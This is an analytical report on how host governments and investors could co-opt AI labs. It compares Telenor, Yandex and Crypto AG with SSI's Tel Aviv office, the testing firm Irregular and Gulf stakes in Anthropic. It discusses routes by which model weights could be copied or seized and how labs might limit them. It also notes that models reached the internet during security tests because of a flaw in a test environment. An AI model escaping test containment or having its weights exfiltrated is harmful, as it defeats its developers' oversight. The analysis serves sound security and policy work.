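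Telenor says in its defence that it had "no real choice", because employees who refused an order risked prison, torture or execution. Norwegian police searched its headquarters on 15 September 2026 on suspicion that it had aided and abetted crimes against humanity, according to Reuters' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*. They are not investigating any individuals. The prosecutor, Espen Hjelmeland Hanken, accepts that Telenor was in a very difficult position, but says the threshold for pleading necessity is high in such a serious case. That same week, a court allowed the customers' class action to proceed. The customers are claiming at least 130 million kroner, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*, and Telenor denies owing them anything.

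The sale caused a second dispute. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) describes a complaint that the Dutch research organisation SOMO filed in July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society groups. The contact point handles complaints under international guidelines for multinational companies. The groups said that Telenor had not properly assessed the risks of its departure, consulted the people affected or disclosed enough information. They feared that the buyer would give the army whatever Telenor had withheld. Myanmar's authorities approved a sale to the Lebanese company M1 Group on condition that M1 had a local partner, and the deal closed in March 2022 for $50 million, according to case documents from Telenor (2025). The claimants' press release, *Myanmar Customers Sue Telecoms Giant Telenor for Sharing Private Data* (2026),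 says that all the customer data and active surveillance technology passed to a military-linked company. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken* reports that Norwegian police also suspect the sale included surveillance equipment under sanctions, without the foreign ministry's permission.

The contact point did not investigate individual cases of data sharing. SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* reports that it thought it "probable" that the shared data could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the army find its opponents. The finding is cautious, and this summary of it comes from the complainants. In its reply, Telenor (2025) disputes several of the conclusions and calls its departure a "forced exit".

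Norway's majority stake in Telenor did little to protect the company's customers. The army had soldiers near Telenor's offices and could act within hours. Norwegian police did not search the company's headquarters until more than five years after the coup.

### Google, Yandex and the price of leaving

Google opened a censored search service for mainland China in January 2006, a few months after Yahoo's part in the Shi Tao case became public. It agreed to remove results that the government objected to, but kept its email and blogging services off mainland servers. Chinese police could therefore order its local staff to censor a search page, but the staff had no stored private email to hand over.

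In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. It said one of their aims had been to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. The Chinese government denied responsibility for such attacks. Google said it would no longer censor its Chinese search results, and in March it redirected mainland users to its site in Hong Kong. It lost most of its Chinese search business to Baidu, a local competitor, but kept some engineers and advertising staff in the country.

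Leaving China ended Google's part in the censorship but did not address the hacking, because the attackers had not needed a Google office there. The issue of censorship returned in 2018, when journalists revealed that Google was working on another censored search service for China. Google abandoned the project after protests from employees and politicians.

Google could leave quickly because China provided a small part of its income. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, had nearly all its revenue and staff in Russia, although its parent company was Dutch and its shares traded in New York. In 2019, under pressure from Russian politicians who wanted to limit foreign ownership, Yandex changed its charter to give a new foundation a special share with the power to block some transfers of intellectual property and of Russian users' data.

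After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Yandex's Dutch parent company spent more than two years separating itself from the Russian business. In February 2024 it announced a sale to a group of Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion. The Russian government required sellers from countries it considered unfriendly to sell for no more than half the market value. The parent had to give up the search engine, the taxi service, the Yandex name and most of the employees. It kept a data centre in Finland, a few young businesses including cloud computing and self-driving cars, and about 1,300 staff. It renamed itself Nebius and now rents out computing power for AI.

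Yandex's founders and shareholders salvaged some value, but the Russian public kept using a search engine that was now entirely Russian-owned. As with Telenor, the host government had a say in who took over.

### The six cases compared

The table uses Freedom House's broad categories for the host states, since its yearly scores do not cover all these events on one scale.

| Firm | Host state and rights record | Hold used | Outcome |
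|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Switzerland, Free | Secret ownership by the CIA and the BND | Foreign agencies read customers' messages for decades |
| NSO Group | Israel, Free | Export licences | Reported use in diplomacy; US restrictions, a court ban and new owners |
| Yahoo | China, Not Free | Order to a local operation | Journalist jailed; settlement and public apology |
| Google | China, Not Free | Censorship as a condition of operating | Withdrawal of mainland search and loss of market share |
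| Telenor | Myanmar, Not Free | Orders backed by threats to staff; approval of the sale | Records handed over; network sold; criminal inquiry and lawsuit under way |
| Yandex | Russia, Not Free | Laws on ownership, data and the terms of sale | Russian business sold at a steep discount |

In the four cases from Not Free states, governments mostly gave orders through the law or by threat, and the companies knew about them. The methods listed in the table for the two Free states were less overt, and in Switzerland the main beneficiaries were foreign. With only six cases, one different choice of company could change this pattern, so it can't support strong conclusions.

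### Why scandals cannot give a rate

All six cases are well known because something went wrong and the public found out. The table would not include a company that quietly refused an improper request, or one that complied and kept it secret. Dividing six by the number of technology firms in contested states would therefore not give the chance of co-option.

The bias can reverse a comparison between countries. Suppose that 1,000 technology firms operate in open states and 1,000 in closed ones, and that governments co-opt 20 firms in the open states and 100 in the closed ones. In open states, journalists and courts expose half the cases, so the public hears of 10. In closed states they expose one in twenty, so the public hears of 5. The closed states would have half as many publicly known cases despite having five times the rate of co-option.

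Counting scandals can also overstate how often governments use firms. Some firms, such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, have lost customers over suspicions that nobody has proved in public. A list of scandals would include them whether or not their governments had ever used them.

A fair estimate would start with a list of every firm that had an office, a server or a large shareholder in a given state on a given date, before anyone knew how things turned out. Researchers would then look equally hard for government demands at each firm. They would still miss well-concealed cases like Crypto, whose owners hid their role for about fifty years. A 1985 survey of Swiss exporters would have recorded the company as independent.

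The cases show that certain methods work. Intelligence agencies have secretly bought a trusted supplier, and governments have obtained users' records through a company's local staff. A lab's managers can't dismiss these dangers as imaginary, even though they can't calculate the probability of either.

### How far an AI lab resembles these firms

AI labs closely resemble Crypto AG in the risk of secret access. Crypto AG's customers could not easily tell that someone had weakened their machines, and a company using an AI model would also struggle to find behaviour that an insider had hidden in it. Ownership can be just as hard to check, because a lab that knows its shareholders' names may still not know on whose behalf they hold the shares.

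A lab that needs permission to export a model or import chips depends, much as NSO did, on officials who may have their own diplomatic aims. NSO's sale also suggests that foreign investors would not free a lab from its host government's control while its headquarters and licensing remained in that country.

The most direct parallel with AI labs is the risk to local staff. Telenor's employees could retrieve the records the army wanted, which gave the army a reason to threaten them. Google's staff in Beijing were safer in this respect because they could not hand over email stored elsewhere. Limiting a foreign office's access in the same way would protect a lab's secrets more than it would protect its staff, since officers may not believe an engineer who says she cannot open the files.

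Labs that sell chatbots hold private records very similar to Yahoo's email. Users tell chatbots about their health, politics and plans, and a government could demand the records to find its critics. A research lab with no customers has no such records, so the Yahoo and Telenor cases apply to it much less.

The comparison with these firms doesn't hold for model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the whole model at once. Telenor handed over records repeatedly for more than a year, so stopping halfway would have protected some of its customers. Pegasus needs constant repair as phone makers fix the flaws it exploits, but a copied model keeps working without its maker if the thief has the computers to run it. Although the copy loses value as better models appear, the lab can't recover it by closing the office or selling the business.

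A lab without customers also has fewer outsiders to notice that something is wrong. Researchers discovered much of what the public knows about Pegasus by examining victims' phones, and WhatsApp sued because the attacks ran through its own service. Someone who copied a research lab's weights might leave traces only in the lab's own logs. If the lab found those traces and sued, it would have to choose, as WhatsApp did, between revealing how it detects intruders and losing the case for lack of detail.

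## Israel: Safe Superintelligence's office in Tel Aviv

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a research lab with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and it has no customers. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 to build a single product, an AI system that is safe and more intelligent than people. SSI calls itself an American company and says it has offices in the two cities because of its roots and the talent there.

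The founders disclosed little else. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, noted that they had not explained how investors would earn a return or whether the company would cap it. The Israeli newspaper Globes called SSI a non-profit at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the billions of dollars investors have since put into it.

The Tel Aviv office is small. In February 2025 SSI leased at most half of a 1,660-square-metre floor in a tower, according to Globes' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence leases Tel Aviv offices*. It was recruiting mainly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in AI, a pool of hundreds of Israelis, and competing for them with Microsoft and Nvidia. A month later, Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* reported that the company was recruiting by word of mouth among friends. Its first hires included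 a Tel Aviv University lecturer on unpaid leave and a handful of researchers from Google. By August 2026 SSI had hired more than 50 people across its two offices, according to Globes, but SSI has not published how many work in each.

SSI's funding is large for a company of that size. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting firm FutureSearch, lists $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist for the same $8 billion total, while Globes puts it at $7 billion. NVIDIA's announcement (2026) calls its investment "substantial" without giving an amount. It says the deal will increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude, and that Nvidia invested after gaining "rare access"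 to the lab's research. Globes names two Israeli investment firms, OurCrowd and VentureIsrael, among SSI's backers, but no government fund.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model within days. But as of 14 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge how much a government would gain from SSI's work. Nvidia's decision to invest after seeing the research is probably the best evidence that the research is valuable, but Nvidia also stands to sell SSI many chips.

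### One project in two offices

An unnamed industry executive who knows the company told Globes in 2025 that SSI has no team leaders, that all its staff share one project, and that there is "no real separation" between its offices in California and Tel Aviv. If that is still true, the Israeli government could find someone in Tel Aviv who understands the lab's main research. Staff at a foreign office that worked only on a side project would have much less to reveal.

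The executive was describing how SSI organises its work, not who may copy its files. Researchers on a shared project usually need to read the code, see experimental results and load checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), but they can do all of this on a remote server. The weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a lab can also limit how much data leaves the server and investigate any large transfer. SSI has not said whether it does this. NVIDIA's announcement does not give the location of the new machines.

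Even with limits on downloads, researchers could reveal what they remember, and for SSI this may be the larger risk. Sutskever said in the announcement that the company has "research that is worthy of scaling up", which suggests that its main asset in July 2026 was a method it had not yet tried at full scale. An engineer could explain a training method in an afternoon, and a government with enough computers could then try it.

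That knowledge also leaves SSI through ordinary staff turnover. Gross went to Meta in 2025, and in February 2026 Globes reported that a senior engineer had left the Tel Aviv office to help found an Israeli start-up. Neither departure is evidence that anyone disclosed secrets, but both show that researchers who leave a lab, in any country, take some of what they learned with them.

### The dispute over Israel's conduct

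Objections to the office rest mostly on Israel's treatment of Palestinians, particularly in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In December 2023 South Africa brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, accusing it of genocide in Gaza. In January 2024 the court found that at least some of the rights South Africa wanted to protect were plausible, and ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts. It issued further orders that spring, but left the question of whether Israel had committed genocide to the final judgment. Israel denies the charge and says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence.

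In July 2024, the same court issued a separate opinion on the occupation rather than the war. It advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and should end as rapidly as possible. The opinion was not binding, and the Israeli government rejected it.

In June 2024, the UN Human Rights Council's Commission of Inquiry accused Israeli authorities of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza, and Palestinian armed groups of war crimes. In a September 2025 report, it concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. The commission is a panel of expert investigators, so its conclusion does not have the force of a court's judgment. Israel's foreign ministry called the report false, said it relied on Hamas, and demanded that the UN abolish the commission.

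Israel's defenders also point to its domestic institutions. In January 2024 its Supreme Court struck down a law that would have stopped judges from overturning government decisions as unreasonable, and Israeli journalists have produced some of the most detailed reporting on the army's use of AI. Critics answer that the courts have seldom restrained military operations in Gaza. They add that in 2024 the government shut down Al Jazeera's operations in Israel and voted to cut official ties with the newspaper Haaretz, which had criticised the war.

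These disputes bear on different risks for SSI. The allegations about Gaza matter most to people deciding whether to associate with the office, and to whether SSI would be complicit if it ever supplied the army. The state of the courts and the press matters more to the risk of co-option, because it affects whether SSI could contest an order and whether the public would hear of it. Israel also has a military censor, who can stop local media from publishing information on security matters. An Israeli newspaper that learned of a secret government demand on an AI lab might be unable to report it, although foreign outlets could.

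### What Israeli law can reach

Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007 requires a licence from the defence ministry to export military equipment, services or know-how. The ministry used its licensing powers to decide who could buy NSO Group's spyware. Sending controlled know-how abroad can count as an export even if nobody pays for it, so in principle a researcher in Tel Aviv would need permission to send controlled technical data to a colleague in Palo Alto. Research on training general-purpose AI is probably outside the law unless it has a military or hacking use, since Israel takes much of its control list from an international agreement that specifies particular weapons and technologies. The ministry could stop research from leaving Israel by refusing a licence. It might learn something from the application, but it would not receive a copy of the weights.

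A separate 1974 order required a licence from the defence ministry to work with encryption products, but exempted many common ones. Nearly every technology company encrypts its files, so rules of this kind could in theory apply to a lab with nothing to sell. They would still be a poor way for the government to obtain a model, because a company that needs permission to use encryption does not have to hand over its keys.

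The security service, Shin Bet, has more intrusive powers. A 2002 law requires telecommunications companies to give it the kinds of communications data that the prime minister specifies. This data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the messages. SSI is not a telecommunications company, so Shin Bet could use this law to get SSI's data only from the firms that carry its calls and internet traffic. The data might show which engineer in Tel Aviv was in constant contact with Palo Alto, and so whom it would be most useful to approach, though it would not contain model weights.

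Shin Bet needs a permit under Israel's wiretapping law to read the content of messages. The prime minister or the defence minister can grant one in national security cases. If the service intercepted an encrypted transfer of model weights, it couldn't read them unless it also had the key or had broken into the sending or receiving computer.

The 2002 law also allows Shin Bet to search premises secretly with the prime minister's permission. This power covers any company's office, and a search could produce the weights if there were a copy in the building. The search must serve one of the service's functions, which centre on terrorism, espionage and other threats to the state. Acquiring a better model for the army would be hard to justify on those grounds, but the government has some room to add functions. In 2020 it had Shin Bet track the phones of people with Covid-19. The Supreme Court then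 ruled that the tracking could not continue without new legislation, and in 2021 it limited the tracking further. Israelis could challenge the tracking because they knew about it, but a company might never learn that its office had been searched.

Reserve duty applies to the lab's employees whether or not the lab has a product. Most Jewish Israeli men and many women do military service after school, and many of them remain liable for call-up until about 40 or later. The army mobilised roughly 300,000 reservists after the October 2023 attack, including many technology workers. It can assign a mobilised engineer to a software project, but the call-up gives it no right to her employer's files. She would still bring her skills and her knowledge of how SSI trains its models. A confidentiality agreement forbids her from sharing that knowledge, but the company would have trouble detecting a breach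 inside a secret unit.

Something similar has reportedly happened at larger companies. The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Israeli military intelligence had used the expertise of reservists from big American technology firms to develop a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian communications. The report relied heavily on unnamed sources and did not accuse the reservists of bringing their employers' code.

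Emergency powers have the widest reach. Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948, which parliament regularly renews. While it lasts, the cabinet can issue emergency regulations that override ordinary laws for up to three months, though they cannot block access to the courts. Ministers could in principle use such a regulation to order any company in Israel to surrender a model, even one that had never sold anything. In late 2023 the government introduced temporary rules that let security agencies give binding instructions to hosting and digital-service companies during serious cyberattacks. These rules show how quickly Israel can create new powers over private computers in wartime, but they are not a precedent for taking a company's technology, because their stated purpose was defence against hackers.

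Even with an emergency order, the Israeli government could obtain the weights only if someone in Tel Aviv could download them. If staff there had only remote access, managers in Palo Alto could disconnect the office as soon as they heard about the order, but an engineer with permission to download the model could comply before they found out.

### Would the government co-opt the lab?

The forum commenter who objected to SSI's choice of Tel Aviv predicted that the Israeli government would co-opt the lab's work. Israel has the legal power to pressure the lab's employees and search its office. It does not appear to have an ordinary peacetime law written to make a research company hand over model weights, so the government would probably need emergency regulations or new legislation to demand them openly.

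Israel has reasons both to seize SSI's work and to leave it alone. Its army has used AI in war, according to press reports, and would presumably like better models. But in late 2026 SSI had only unreleased research, while other companies were selling capable models. The army has bought cloud and AI services from American firms including Microsoft, and buying is easier than coercing a lab and then finishing its work. Israel also wants foreign technology companies to stay. Globes described Sutskever's choice of Tel Aviv as good news for the local industry at a time of controversy over the country's image. If the government seized one lab's model and the news got out, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia would have reason to reconsider what they keep in their Israeli offices.

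This restraint would matter most if SSI built a superintelligence, but it could weaken then, because the model could be worth more to Israel than the goodwill of every foreign company in the country.

As for opportunity, SSI's staff in Tel Aviv work on the lab's central project, if the executive cited by Globes was right. Outsiders do not know whether these employees can copy the model weights or how many of them have military reserve duties.

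There is no public evidence that the Israeli government has asked SSI for anything or used the lab's research. This is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders would probably see little even if it had. Globes reported that SSI's employees do not say on social media that they work there, and that the company keeps its distance from the press. Better evidence could come from a former employee, a court filing or the company itself. Without revealing its research, SSI could publish a count of government requests, as large internet companies do, and say in which country it keeps its model weights and whether anyone in Tel Aviv can copy them.

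The commenter's prediction therefore goes well beyond the evidence. More plausibly, Israel could obtain some of the lab's know-how through its staff, but could obtain the weights only if SSI had been careless about access or an insider helped.

### American incorporation, the founders' ties and California

SSI describes itself as an American company, which offers some protection. Its American directors can refuse an order from a foreign ministry, and the company can ask the US government for help. Israel depends on American military aid, so it would find US pressure hard to ignore. But Israeli police can still enter the Tel Aviv office, and Israeli engineers can still be called up for reserve duty. The US government might also prefer not to quarrel with an ally over a company that most voters have never heard of.

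The founders' backgrounds provide an innocent explanation for the office. Wrobel reported in *OpenAI co-founder creates a new AI startup with a research lab* that Sutskever lived in Jerusalem until he moved to Canada at 16. People often open an office where they know whom to hire, so the choice need not reflect the founders' view of the government. A childhood in Jerusalem is no evidence that Sutskever is more willing to help Israel, though some critics might argue that his ties make him so. If he were, closing the Tel Aviv office would change very little, because he would still run the company.

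The strongest reply to the objection that a government might want the technology SSI develops in Tel Aviv is that the company is just as exposed in Palo Alto. The American government has legal powers over SSI, its managers and its supply of chips, and its dispute with Anthropic showed that it will put pressure on an AI developer.

The US government already has a way to reach SSI's research through the Palo Alto office. The Tel Aviv office gives the Israeli government one too, so the lab has to protect its work from both. The extra risk may be small if staff in Tel Aviv can't copy the model weights. It also has to be weighed against the benefit of hiring researchers who might not move to California, and SSI has published too little for outsiders to make that comparison.

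### Irregular, a testing firm with access to other labs' models

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models before their release, raises a similar question about Tel Aviv. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* calls it an Israeli company. *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor în care modele AI ale*, from the Romanian news channel Antena 3, cites the American broadcaster CNBC in placing Irregular's headquarters in Tel Aviv. All seven Irregular jobs advertised on startups.gallery, a site for start-up vacancies, were in Tel Aviv. Irregular (2025), the press release announcing the $80 million in funding, was issued from San Francisco, but that does not show where the company is based. Its main base is almost certainly Tel Aviv, although these sources do not establish where it is incorporated.

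Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the startup had about 35 employees in August 2026 and that its staff get access to models still in development. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, so an intelligence service that recruited someone there might learn about several labs' unreleased models, whereas recruiting someone at SSI would expose only SSI's.

On the other hand, a tester rarely needs the weights. It can usually send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's own servers, so a thief at Irregular might find no model to copy. But Irregular tries to find out whether a model can discover security flaws or get past defences, and how someone might misuse it. A government's hackers would want those results before the developer had fixed the problems.

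Israeli export controls are also more likely to apply to Irregular than to SSI. Calcalist reports that Irregular's tests include getting past antivirus software and carrying out autonomous offensive operations. Tools built for such tests resemble the spyware that Israel's defence ministry already licenses much more than a method for training a general-purpose model does. Calcalist also reports that Irregular has government clients. If the Israeli government were ever one of them, it might be able to ask for findings as a customer, without using any legal power.

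An accident in 2026 showed how much several developers depend on one supplier, Irregular. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the internet during security tests that should have kept them offline. Globes reports that, according to Irregular, all three incidents came from the same fault in its test environment, which Anthropic discovered first. Irregular says it has dealt with the fault, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with it. Nothing suggests that any government was involved. But one mistake at a company of a few dozen people affected three of the largest AI developers, and refusing to open an office in Israel would not have protected a developer that sent its models to Irregular for testing.

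## The Gulf states: shareholders and data centres

State investment funds from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar own shares in Anthropic. Those shares could give the two governments influence over the company through votes, access to its plans, or its need for more money. Neither government can send police to Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, as Israel can to Safe Superintelligence's office in Tel Aviv. OpenAI's position is closer to Safe Superintelligence's, because it is helping to build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

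### Amodei's change of mind

Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024, citing national security, according to Kurko. It was less strict about the Emirates. An Emirati investment firm bought part of the stake of about 8% in Anthropic that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. The purchase gave Anthropic a Gulf shareholder but no new capital, because the money went to FTX and its creditors.

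In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a message that WIRED obtained, that the company would now seek Gulf investment itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that taking money from the Emirates and Qatar would "enrich dictators", but thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for a business to follow.

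Amodei's main reason was the amount of money available. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and said that staying at the frontier of AI would be "substantially harder" without it. He also worried about competitors. OpenAI had launched a $500 billion data-centre project that January, backed by an Emirati state fund, and in May the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia had joined President Trump on a tour of the Gulf. Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by drawing closer to the region's governments. He argued that without a common position across the industry, Anthropic had to deal with the problem alone.

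This explains why a lab would want the money, but it doesn't show that the money is harmless. Anthropic's decision also made the race harder to stop, because any other lab that wanted to refuse Gulf investment now had one fewer ally.

Amodei wanted the investments to be "narrowly scoped" and purely financial, so that no investor would gain leverage over Anthropic. But he conceded that an investor could gain "some soft power" by implying that it would join future rounds, which would make its later requests a little harder to resist. He also feared that the company might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests.

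### What MGX and Qatar bought

In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, in its first big fundraising after the memo (Anthropic, 2025). The investors included the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and GIC, which belongs to the government of Singapore.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX then joined a $65 billion round in the spring that valued the company at $965 billion. EnterpriseAM also lists investment vehicles linked to two other Emirati groups, Mubadala and IHC, among Anthropic's backers.

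The Emirati AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set up MGX in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. His government role is not evidence that he has used an investment for security purposes, and a state can want good returns. But Amodei's phrase "purely financial" can only describe the terms of the shares, not what a shareholder led by a national security adviser hopes to get from them.

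MGX also has stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and QIA has one in xAI. A fund that invests in several competing labs may depend less on any one lab than that lab depends on the fund. If one lab refuses a request, the fund can put more money into a competitor, which is the race Amodei described.

### What a small shareholder can and cannot do

Shareholders in a Delaware company can generally vote on directors and mergers, receive any dividends, and sue the directors on the company's behalf. They can also inspect certain records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper purpose. None of these rights entitles them to the company's source code or model weights, or lets them give instructions to staff.

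A large investor in a private company can negotiate extra rights, such as regular financial reports, an observer at board meetings, or the option to buy into later rounds. An observer can't vote but hears the board's plans, which could interest a government more than a vote would. Contractual rights to information usually end when the company goes public.

American law gives foreign funds a reason to accept fewer rights when they invest. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign stake in a business that handles critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. A fund can usually avoid such a review by taking none of these. The law therefore discourages formal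 influence but does little about soft power, which an investor can have without any special rights.

Voting gives the Gulf funds very little influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives each ordinary Class A share one vote. A single special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. A fund with 5% of the ordinary shares would have about 2.5% of the votes on general matters, and all the ordinary shareholders together would have 49.9%, too few to outvote the founders.

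### How much a fund can own without appearing

The filing does not show how much of Anthropic the Gulf funds own. EnterpriseAM reports that none of them held the 5% that would have required Anthropic to disclose the stake. At the spring round's $965 billion valuation, 5% of the company would be worth $48.25 billion, so a fund just below the threshold could own about $48 billion of Anthropic without appearing in the list of large shareholders.

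The calculation simplifies the rule, which applies to each class of voting shares separately. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder had about 240 million Class A shares before the sale, or roughly 3.6% of the class. A 5% stake in the class would therefore be about 333 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the public offering price of $83 a share. Anthropic also has non-voting shares, mostly held by business partners, and a fund that owned some of those could hold more than $28 billion in stock without crossing the threshold.

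Neither sum is an estimate of what MGX or QIA owns. A fund would have had to provide about three-quarters of the $65 billion spring round to acquire 5% of the company in that round alone. Both funds probably own much less than 5%, but even a stake of a few billion dollars could give Anthropic a reason to please the fund that holds it. Anthropic could show how much they own by publishing the name and stake of every state-owned shareholder.

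Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that trading began on the 19th and that six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

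The listing should weaken the soft power that worried Amodei, because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public and more easily replace a fund that decides not to invest. A large Gulf shareholder also can't easily threaten to sell in the short term, because holders of more than 0.5% face restrictions on selling for up to a year, with some exceptions, according to The Tech Portal.

But Anthropic still needs a lot of money. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months, and revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, will cover part of it. If stock market investors lost enthusiasm for AI before the larger bills arrived, a sovereign fund still willing to invest could quickly regain its influence.

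### Stargate UAE

Unlike a shareholding, a data centre puts machines within reach of the host state's police. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Under the plan, G42 builds the site in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and Oracle operate the computers, and the US government decides who may receive the chips. The site is due to grow to one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42, so the same official heads both OpenAI's local partner and one of OpenAI's shareholders.

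If OpenAI used the Abu Dhabi site to answer users' questions, it would have to keep a copy of a model's weights there, because the model would run on the local chips. It would not need to keep weights there if it used the site only to store or process data. The first use seems more likely, because the project's supporters promote it as a way to serve customers across the region.

Encryption can protect the weights on disk and in transit, and some newer chips can keep them encrypted in memory. But people who control the building have years to look for weaknesses in the machines. Jesse Marks, chief executive of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, which he called the "panopticon effect". OpenAI could limit the damage by running only older or smaller models in Abu Dhabi, though that would make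 the site less useful to customers who want the best models.

Governments have found a legal answer to the same problem for their own data. Estonia keeps copies of important databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. Emirati officials are interested in such "digital embassies", according to EnterpriseAM, although no Gulf state has one yet. Companies do not have embassies, but Washington could ask Abu Dhabi for similar protection for American labs' machines, though this would depend on Abu Dhabi's willingness to keep its promise.

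### The chip rule of July 2026

The host state also depends on the US government. American designers supply nearly all the advanced chips the Gulf wants, and Washington has been slow to release them. In May 2026, a year after the two countries announced a large chip deal, the policy researcher Georgia Adamson said that the United States had approved only a fraction of the promised chips and that none had arrived, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026).

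Two months later the US Commerce Department relaxed its rules. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that, from 10 July, Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and certain American AI companies with operations in the country could receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Other buyers in the UAE still need one. The department also said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

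*Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. EnterpriseAM points out that the rule does not define "becoming" an American company. They might have to move their headquarters, find an American parent or change their shareholders. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring.

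The deadline gives the United States leverage over the same Emirati group that owns shares in American labs. If MGX tried to use its stake to obtain a model or a secret, Washington could let G42's approval lapse or refuse MGX's own licences. As with any export licence, the threat would weaken once the chips had arrived.

This protection depends on the US government's willingness to use it. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, World Liberty Financial, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the approval of chip exports, but they have not proved that it did. The UAE's military ties with Washington could also explain the favourable rule. Still, a lab that counts on the American government to restrain a Gulf shareholder should consider what else the two governments want from each other.

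Saudi Arabia's access to advanced chips is less secure than the UAE's. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, and the UAE's G42 each received approval in 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The UAE has since gained a standing status in the export rules, while Saudi Arabia still relies on a licence that officials can revoke for a particular product or user.

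### Strikes on Amazon's data centres

A state can also threaten a lab's computers without any legal claim to them. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes on two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE damaged two of the company's data-centre zones there. In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of those zones, according to EnterpriseAM. Adamson blamed Iran for attacks on data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the American military.

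An attack of this kind does not give the attacker a model, and a lab with copies elsewhere would lose computing power but not its weights. The larger problem is that engineers who have only hours to move a model out of a region under attack may copy it to a site with weaker security, or give more people access than they normally would. A lab that uses Gulf data centres therefore needs to plan in advance how it would move or erase the weights.

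The Revolutionary Guards' explanation also matters for labs that consider themselves civilian, because an army may treat a data centre as a military target on account of one customer, whatever the others use it for. Operators spend $5–20 million per site on fences and gatehouses, which offer little protection against missiles.

The strikes have not stopped construction. The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity and another 2.2 gigawatts under construction, according to the property firm JLL, as cited by EnterpriseAM.

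### A test of investor influence

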